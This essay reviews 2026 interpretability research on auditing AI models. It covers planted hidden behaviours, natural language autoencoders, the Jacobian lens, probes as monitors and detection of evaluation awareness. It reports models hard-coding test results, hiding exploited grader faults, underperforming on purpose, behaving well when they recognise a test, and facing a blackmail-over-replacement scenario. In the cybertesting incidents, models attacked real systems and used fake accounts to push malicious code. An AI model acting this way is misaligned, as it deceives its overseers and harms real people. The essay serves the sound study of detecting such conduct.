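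The best black-box tool, text continuation, also benefited from the training, because a model that has learned its behaviour from documents can reveal it when continuing raw text. Text continuation succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on models trained this way. On models that had learned from conversations and had the tougher training against confessing, no tool improved on plain chat by more than about two points.

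One model was biased against AI regulation, and an investigator using only chat found this in 1 run out of 16. With an SAE, the investigator noticed features for AI governance and criticism of government, asked the model about them, and found the bias in 8 runs. Peng, Movva and colleagues recommend using SAEs this way, as a source of suggestions to check by other means. But with black-box tools for either prefilling or text continuation, the investigator found the bias in 15 runs.

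In another case, the investigator had useful evidence but did not follow it up. The model cheated at impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code. A tool can therefore do badly in such a benchmark because the investigator misused it, as also happened with black-box tools.

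Black-box tools also fail. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models that secretly favour a particular party, but only under certain conditions. Black-box audits couldn't reliably distinguish them from ordinary models unless the auditor already knew whom the model favoured. Sheshadri and colleagues also mention a game in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that underperformed on purpose. These results show that the lead of black-box tools depends on asking something that brings the behaviour out, but they don't show that internal tools would have succeeded.

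### Planted rules and natural behaviour

There is now good reason to doubt that planted behaviours resemble the ones that models develop by themselves, which would make these comparisons matter less. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant the same three quirks in small models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food and a habit of bringing up submarines in military conversations. They adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often whichever method had planted it, and then tried to detect the quirks with four white-box tools, including activation oracles and the logit lens.

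The tools' success depended greatly on how the quirk was trained into the model, even though the resulting behaviour was about equally strong. The more realistic method included the quirk in the model's original training instead of adding it at the end, and this often made the model harder to interpret. Models that learned a quirk by imitating another model's answers were generally much harder still. SAEs gave so little valid signal that Szablewski and colleagues left them out of the main results.

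In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd behaviour that they had not planted, from models responding to real users' prompts, and had an AI agent look for the cause by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was given a short function called randomNum(max, min) and answered that randomNum(10, 2) gives numbers from 2 to 9, but the code gives 2 to 11. The error appeared in 26 of 30 replies. After the agent renamed the two parameters a and b, it appeared in 1 of 30, so the original names had caused the error.

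The researchers turned each such edit into a test question about whether that change to the prompt would change the behaviour. They counted the answer as yes if the edit had moved the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as no if it had moved it by 15 or less. A language model then predicted the answer from the conversation, either alone or with one of three tools that read activations: SAEs, activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders, which describe an activation in a sentence or two.

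None of the tools improved the predictions. This held for two main target models and for predictors from three companies, even after an AI agent spent a night trying to make the tools more useful. The tools' outputs changed the predictions, but the cases where they helped were offset by cases where they misled.

Karvonen and colleagues convincingly explain why these results differ from those for planted quirks. A model trained to hide the word "gold" has gold-related activations even in conversations that never mention gold, so an auditor only has to look for a concept that doesn't belong. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something already in the prompt. The tools' outputs mentioned both the cause, such as parameter names, and the effect, such as an error, but almost never that one caused the other. The natural-language autoencoder's output included the causal link in 0.6 per cent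 of cases where an edit changed the behaviour.

They also looked at four published cases where natural-language autoencoders had suggested why a model misbehaved. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because somebody had translated some of the prompts in its training data but not the replies. In all four cases, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. This weakens the argument that internal tools are valuable mainly for suggesting causes. But four cases are very few, and guessing a cause doesn't show that the guess is right.

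Self-explanation did better after training. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour, and the predictions improved substantially, even on kinds of prompt that were not in the training data. But a different model trained on the same examples predicted the original model's behaviour equally well. The models had apparently learned about their behaviour from the examples rather than from access to their own internals.

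The experiment has limits that favour output-based explanations. The researchers kept only behaviours with a clear cause that anyone could find by editing the prompt. Internal tools would be most valuable where no such edit exists, for instance when a model may have behaved well because it recognised a test without saying so. The researchers also excluded patching and steering because they considered them too close to running the experiment itself, and they didn't include gradient attribution or relevance patching, the two white-box methods that had helped with the decision trees.

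## Internal evidence in the study of deployed models

When a deployed model does something strange, investigators have no deliberately planted rule to check an explanation against. They can only gather evidence from several sources and see whether it agrees. In 2026 Anthropic published two new methods for reading activations that suit this work, one that writes paragraphs and one that lists words.

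### From an activation to a paragraph and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that its code is ordinary text instead of a list of feature strengths. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model they want to study:

1. The verbalizer receives one activation vector, inserted into its prompt where the vector for a word would normally go, and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
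2. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and produces a vector. It is a copy of the model cut off at the layer the activation came from.
3. Training compares the two vectors. It adjusts the reconstructor to bring them closer together, and rewards the verbalizer for texts that make this easier.

The score is the fraction of variance explained, where h is the activation, ĥ the reconstruction and h̄ the average activation:

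FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

In the four-neuron code for coloured shapes, red at strength 4 with a circle at strength 2 gives (3, 1, 3, 1). Suppose the verbalizer writes "strong red, faint circle", and the reconstructor turns this into red at strength 5 and a circle at strength 1, which gives (3, 2, 3, 2). The squared error is 2. If activations typically lie at a squared distance of 10 from their average, errors of this size give an FVE of 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. Anthropic's NLAs for three Claude models reached FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8.

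The text can score well without making sense. For example, the verbalizer could write "apple" for the picture above, and the reconstructor could learn that "apple" means (3, 1, 3, 1). In some early experiments, the text degenerated into gibberish while the score rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues now first train both copies on summaries written by another Claude model, which gets the FVE to about 0.3 or 0.4 before the main training begins. To check for private codes, they also paraphrased the finished texts, shuffled their points or translated them into French. These changes lowered the score only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on what the words mean.

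### What a sentence can express

A dictionary of features might show that "test", "deceive" and "user" are active together. A sentence can add that the assistant seems to be undergoing a test of whether it will deceive the user. Chalmers pointed out that listing a system's concepts is not the same as knowing its attitudes, which text can at least express. With text, the investigator also doesn't have to collect examples for each feature and guess a label.

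The drawback is that we can't check the parts of a sentence one at a time, whereas we can remove a single SAE feature and see what changes. For an NLA, the nearest equivalent is to edit the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", which Claude Opus 4.6 completes with "rabbit". They changed the rabbits, habits and carrots in the verbalizer's text to mice, houses and cheese. Then they ran the old and new texts through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activations at the end of the first line. When the added vector was large enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and usually chose "mouse" or "house". But this worked only about half the time, and some of the results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

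Pushing a model towards text about mice might make it write "mouse", whatever it was planning. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asks for a random odd number, but the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) contains a formula that rewards even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's text and steered the model with the difference between the two versions, odd answers became much more common. A random push of the activations had less effect. The edit didn't mention any particular number, so this is better evidence that the text described something the model was using. The behaviour itself depends on small details of the prompt and doesn't seem to reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.

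### Details that aren't there

NLA texts often contain false statements. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one text named a source that the passage doesn't mention, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. The way the texts are scored helps explain why such statements persist. If the verbalizer adds "painted in Spain" to its description of the red circle and the phrase doesn't affect the reconstructor's output, the reconstruction error stays the same, so training doesn't discourage the addition. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training.

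Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some ways to tell the true claims from the false ones. Claims about the general theme are more reliable than names and quotations, and claims that recur at several neighbouring words are more often true. Deleting a true claim also tends to worsen the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect varies too much to show whether any single claim is true.

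The claims discussed so far are about the prompt, so anyone can check them by reading it. An auditor mostly wants claims about what the model believed or intended, which can't be checked against any text. Repetition may also be less reassuring for these claims, because a verbalizer that draws the wrong conclusion from a cue could draw it again wherever that cue is present.

The verbalizer is a large language model, so it can infer things that the activation doesn't contain. A linear probe is much less able to do this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that the verbalizer is fundamentally a black box. I think an NLA text is closer to a witness statement than to a measurement, though it can still be very useful.

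### A correct answer that contradicted the tool

One case from the audit before Opus 4.6's release shows how an NLA can contribute. A user asked the model to calculate a sum by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the code tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy.

Judging from the output alone, the model could have been deliberately lying about what the tool returned. The NLA texts suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and went back to that result in its reply. They referred to deception only at the misreported answer, not at the words leading up to it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model registered the mismatch rather than planning to deceive.

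They then drew an attribution graph for the same reply. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model was still processing the question, and this early answer influenced the reply more strongly than the tool's 492 did. The graph doesn't depend on the verbalizer, so its agreement with the NLA texts is good evidence that the model calculated an answer early. It is weaker evidence that the model had no intent to deceive, because that claim rests on where certain words appeared in the NLA texts.

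NLA texts also helped to explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The texts mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and before the prompt mentioned vodka. This led the team to the half-translated training data. However, Karvonen and colleagues showed that a description of the behaviour was enough to guess that cause.

### Unspoken signs of being tested

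The most important use of NLAs in the audit concerned evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave differently with real users. Its test answers look the same whether or not it would, much as loan networks A and B made the same decisions on the bank's first 1,000 applicants.

One of Anthropic's tests checks whether a model will resort to blackmail when it learns that an engineer called Kyle is about to replace it and is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 didn't blackmail Kyle, and it never mentioned in its written reasoning that it might be in a test. But an NLA text from that run included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

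Nobody can check this by observing the model's belief directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should raise or lower that belief. For each transcript, they took NLA texts at 50 random points in the model's replies and counted the model as aware of being tested if any of the 50 texts referred to a test.

| Change | Expected effect | Transcripts counted as aware |
|---|---|---|
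| Tests instead of real use | more | over 5% on 10 of 16 tests, against 4% of real coding sessions |
| Steering towards or away from "this is a test" | more or fewer | rose or fell as expected on all six tests |
| Rewriting prompts to look more realistic | fewer | equal or lower on all 11 tests, with several differences within the noise |

On seven of those ten tests, the model's writing never mentioned being tested. This is the clearest case so far where internal evidence from a deployed model showed something that its written reasoning left out.

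The percentages mean little on their own. If each NLA text had only a 1 per cent chance of mentioning a test, 39 per cent of transcripts would still count as aware, because each transcript has 50 texts. The 4 per cent for coding sessions is 2 transcripts out of 50, and both were conversations about designing tests. The method can also miss awareness that the model states openly. On the blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than a simple reading of the model's words did. This is partly because it samples only 50 points from a long reply, but even the NLA texts right next to an open mention of testing didn't reflect it.

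It is also unclear what counts as awareness. One text counted as awareness described the model as "thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" (GPQA is a set of hard science questions used to test models). But a student can notice that a homework problem looks like an old exam question without believing they are sitting an exam. Realistic rewording removes both the exam format and the reason to suspect a test, so it can't separate the two. Steering is more informative because it leaves the prompt unchanged, but it shows that the NLA can detect the concept, not that the concept changed the model's behaviour.

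Asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test takes less work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer NLAs because the model might lie, or might work out the answer only when asked. Both concerns are reasonable, but the second also applies to the verbalizer, which might work out the answer itself, although it has less information to infer it from because it receives one activation at a time.

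### An audit without the training data

To test whether NLAs help with a whole investigation, the team returned to a model for which the correct answer was already known, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained for the auditing game that Samuel Marks and colleagues devised. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 faults in the automated graders used in training. For example, the graders supposedly gave recipes higher scores for including chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these faults and to hide that it was doing so. An investigating agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded if it discovered that the model knew its odd habits exploited errors in the graders.

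| What else the investigator could search | Effect of adding an NLA | Effect of adding an SAE |
|---|---|---|
| No training data | more successes | no reliable gain |
| Only the data from the first stage of training | none | no reliable gain |
| All the training data | more successes | no reliable gain |

The first row matters most because outside auditors rarely get the training data. In a typical success, the investigator got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, and the NLA texts from that reply described the addition as a known grader bias. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the habits. In the middle row, the NLA was mostly a distraction, because the investigator could search for "reward model" and find the invented study almost immediately.

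The first row calls for caution because the NLA began as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained information about the invented study. Its mentions of the study may have come from those weights as well as from the activation. Applying the same verbalizer to activations from an ordinary Haiku would help separate these two sources. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from internals, since they thought the earlier rules undervalued it. The results also depended heavily on the layer. An NLA trained at a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned the grader biases as a group, while one trained at a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned only particular habits.

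The objective was also planted, so this success is compatible with the failure of NLA texts to help Karvonen and colleagues with natural behaviour.

### The Jacobian lens

The second new tool, the Jacobian lens (J-lens), is much simpler. The logit lens skips the later layers, so it fails when they would have changed the vector into something else. The J-lens first estimates how those layers would change the vector.

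A Jacobian is a table of slopes. The entry in row i and column j records how far number i at the end of the network moves when number j in the middle layer moves slightly. The slopes differ from one text to another, so the J-lens averages them over a large number of positions to get a single table J for each layer. It then reads the activation h as

word scores = W_U × normalize(J h)

Here W_U is the table the model itself uses to turn its last vector into a score for every word.

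A simple network might have two numbers per layer, where the final score for "river" is the first number and the score for "Paris" is the second. If the middle layer holds (2, 0), the logit lens gives "river". But if the later layers, on average, turn each unit of the first number into (0.2, 1), then J h is (0.4, 2), and the J-lens gives "Paris".

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, build a theory on this tool. They take the idea of a workspace from the study of human consciousness. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), most brain activity, such as adjusting our posture, is automatic, but we can describe, control and reason with a small part of it. Gurnee and colleagues argue that language models similarly have a limited set of representations that they could put into words, including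 intermediate reasoning steps that they don't write down. Their candidate for this set is the J-space, the set of vectors that are sums of a few J-lens directions.

The theory requires that a model's reports and inferences draw on the same representation. Interventions are essential to testing this, but some provide stronger evidence than others. The J-lens direction for "Paris" is constructed so that it tends to raise the score for "Paris", so adding it and seeing the model write "Paris" would prove little. A more demanding test swaps one intermediate idea for another and checks whether conclusions that depend on it also change. Replacing Texas with California, for example, changed Austin to Sacramento. If one swap changes both what the model reports and what it infers, the two draw on the same representation.

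Anthropic invited outsiders to comment on its global workspace paper. The first commentary is by the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, and another, by Neel Nanda, includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an openly available model. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* concludes that the J-space clearly picks out something significant, whether or not it resembles a global workspace in the brain. The reviewer gives the theory some credit for useful predictions, but warns that it is easy to read too much into an analysis made after the results are known. The paper hardly changed the reviewer's view on whether models are conscious, a question that doesn't need to be settled to explain their behaviour.

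Averaging is a weak point of the method. If nine positions each give a slope of 1 and one noisy position gives −9, the average is 0 and the concept disappears from the readout. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) proposed a fix in *Circuits Updates* called the J++ lens. It sorts a layer's activations into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each, and combines them with learned weights that mostly discard the clusters with poor readouts. It also replaces ordinary slopes with a form of relevance propagation, the same kind of correction that made relevance patching the best internal tool on the decision trees. The result is still one table per layer. In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, the J++ lens revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens, though they describe the work as preliminary.

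A J-lens is a fixed calculation, so unlike an NLA, it can't produce a made-up story about Korean chronicles. But it returns only a list of words, which the reader has to connect, and it may miss an idea that has no word of its own.

### Mythos 5 on the live internet

In August 2026 UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported that models it was testing had attacked real people and organizations. The task was a hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the usual safeguards against cyber misuse. They ran the exercise 122 times across several models. In 10 runs a model took unauthorized action on the live internet, for a total of 19 actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting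 incident* (2026) reports that those 17 came from 9 of the model's 43 runs.

Outputs were enough to establish what happened, and internal evidence could not make this part much clearer. The records showed attempts to insert malicious code into an open-source project. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve such code.

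The records did not show whether the model knew that its targets were real. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes the institute's researchers as unsure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action". The answer affects the remedy, because a model that mistakes the real world for an exercise needs different training from one that knows the difference and carries on. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had attributed this incident, and others that Anthropic itself had found, to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task, though the company's detailed analysis was still under way.

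A black-box investigator would want to rerun the exercise with one change, such as adding a line stating that the internet connection is real. The rerun would need a simulated internet, because the model should not be allowed to attack real developers again, and the model may recognise the simulation. Internal methods have an advantage here because an investigator with the weights can feed the saved transcript back through the model and recompute its activations at the moment it created a fake account, without letting it act. Lindsey describes such investigations, including this one, as a natural job for interpretability because they often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

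The readings would still need interpretation. "This looks like a hacking exercise" would be a true description of the task as well as a possible excuse, and an NLA text could easily fail to separate the two. More convincing evidence would be that representations of a fictional setting weakened when the developer replied, or that steering against them changed the model's next step.

Anthropic and the institute published separate reports in October. According to XenoSpectrum, both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but they disagreed about whether newer models had behaved better because of improved training or because they were better at noticing tests. Repeating the same exercise can't settle this, since newer models would be expected to behave well in it under either explanation. Anthropic had access to its models' internals, but this didn't produce an answer that both sides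 accepted.

### Reading millions of conversations

The other incidents show how much of this work still depends on text. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests by an outside company. The instructions said the setting was a simulation with no internet access, but it was misconfigured. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some transcripts with internet access, and a fourth case emerged in August.

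Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2 per cent. Claude read those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Such a filter works because connecting to the internet leaves a visible trace, but a model's belief about whether the connection is real may not leave one.

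An NLA could not have done this job, because it generates about 500 tokens (word fragments) for each activation it explains. Explaining 50 activations in each of the 9.2 million flagged transcripts would require 230 billion tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every position in even one transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens, and the transcript of a hacking exercise can easily be longer than that.

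Probes are the internal method best suited to live traffic, because the model has already computed the activations. If the activation vector has 5,000 entries, a linear probe needs about 5,000 multiplications per word fragment, compared with about a billion for a separate monitor with a billion weights. A J-lens restricted to a short list of worrying words needs little more computation than a handful of probes, and *Anthropic's J-Lens*, an engineer's analysis of the method's computing requirements, finds that it adds almost none to running the model.

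Two studies from January 2026 compared probes with text-reading monitors for detecting misuse, and both ended up combining them. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic screened all traffic with classifiers that needed little computation and sent only suspicious exchanges to ones that needed more. The system combined linear probes with classifiers that read the text. It used about a fortieth of the computation of their baseline text classifier and refused 0.05 per cent of production traffic. In *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini*, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that existing probes performed poorly when inputs changed from short to long. New probe designs helped, and pairing a probe with a language model prompted to judge the text gave the best accuracy for little computation.

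If a probe passes only 2 per cent of traffic to a more compute-intensive monitor, that monitor reads a fiftieth of what it otherwise would. But the monitor never sees what the probe misses, so the probe has to catch nearly every harmful request, even if it raises many false alarms. A refusal rate on live traffic doesn't measure those misses, since nobody knows how many harmful requests the traffic contained. A company can supply thousands of examples of the requests for dangerous help that these probes detect, but it has far fewer examples of a model quietly deciding to deceive someone.

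### Two laboratories change course

The two laboratories that did most to develop the internal approach have moved away from explaining whole networks. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, described their team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well, chosen to suit the team's particular strengths. The team had already made SAEs a lower priority after its disappointing results on harmful requests.

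Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, illustrates the reasoning behind the pivot with Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods. He wants researchers to choose an objective task that stands in for a real safety goal and test whether their method improves the result. An elegant account of a mechanism no longer counts as success by itself. This standard is close to requiring that a "better" explanation perform better on a stated test. Its weakness is that a method can do well on the stand-in task for the wrong reason, as a probe can on its training examples.

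Anthropic followed on 3 December 2026, when Lindsey wrote that its interpretability team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It changed course partly to investigate incidents and anticipate how training will shape a model's conduct, and partly because models' written reasoning is becoming harder to monitor. It still does basic science, but now studies models at several levels of abstraction instead of expecting one set of components to explain everything.

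Neither team has concluded that outputs are enough, and Anthropic expects to need internal evidence more as models write less down. Both have set aside the hope of a complete account of a model, and so of showing that it contains nothing dangerous, which can't be shown by a tool that finds evaluation awareness in some transcripts.

Cammarata, at Goodfire, still defends the goal of full decomposition, but not the dictionaries that Anthropic and DeepMind spent years building. He would study a network's own neurons and circuits directly and have many AI agents run experiments to test each explanation. This answers one practical objection, that full decomposition would take too much human labour, but someone would still have to turn the agents' findings into an account that a person could use.
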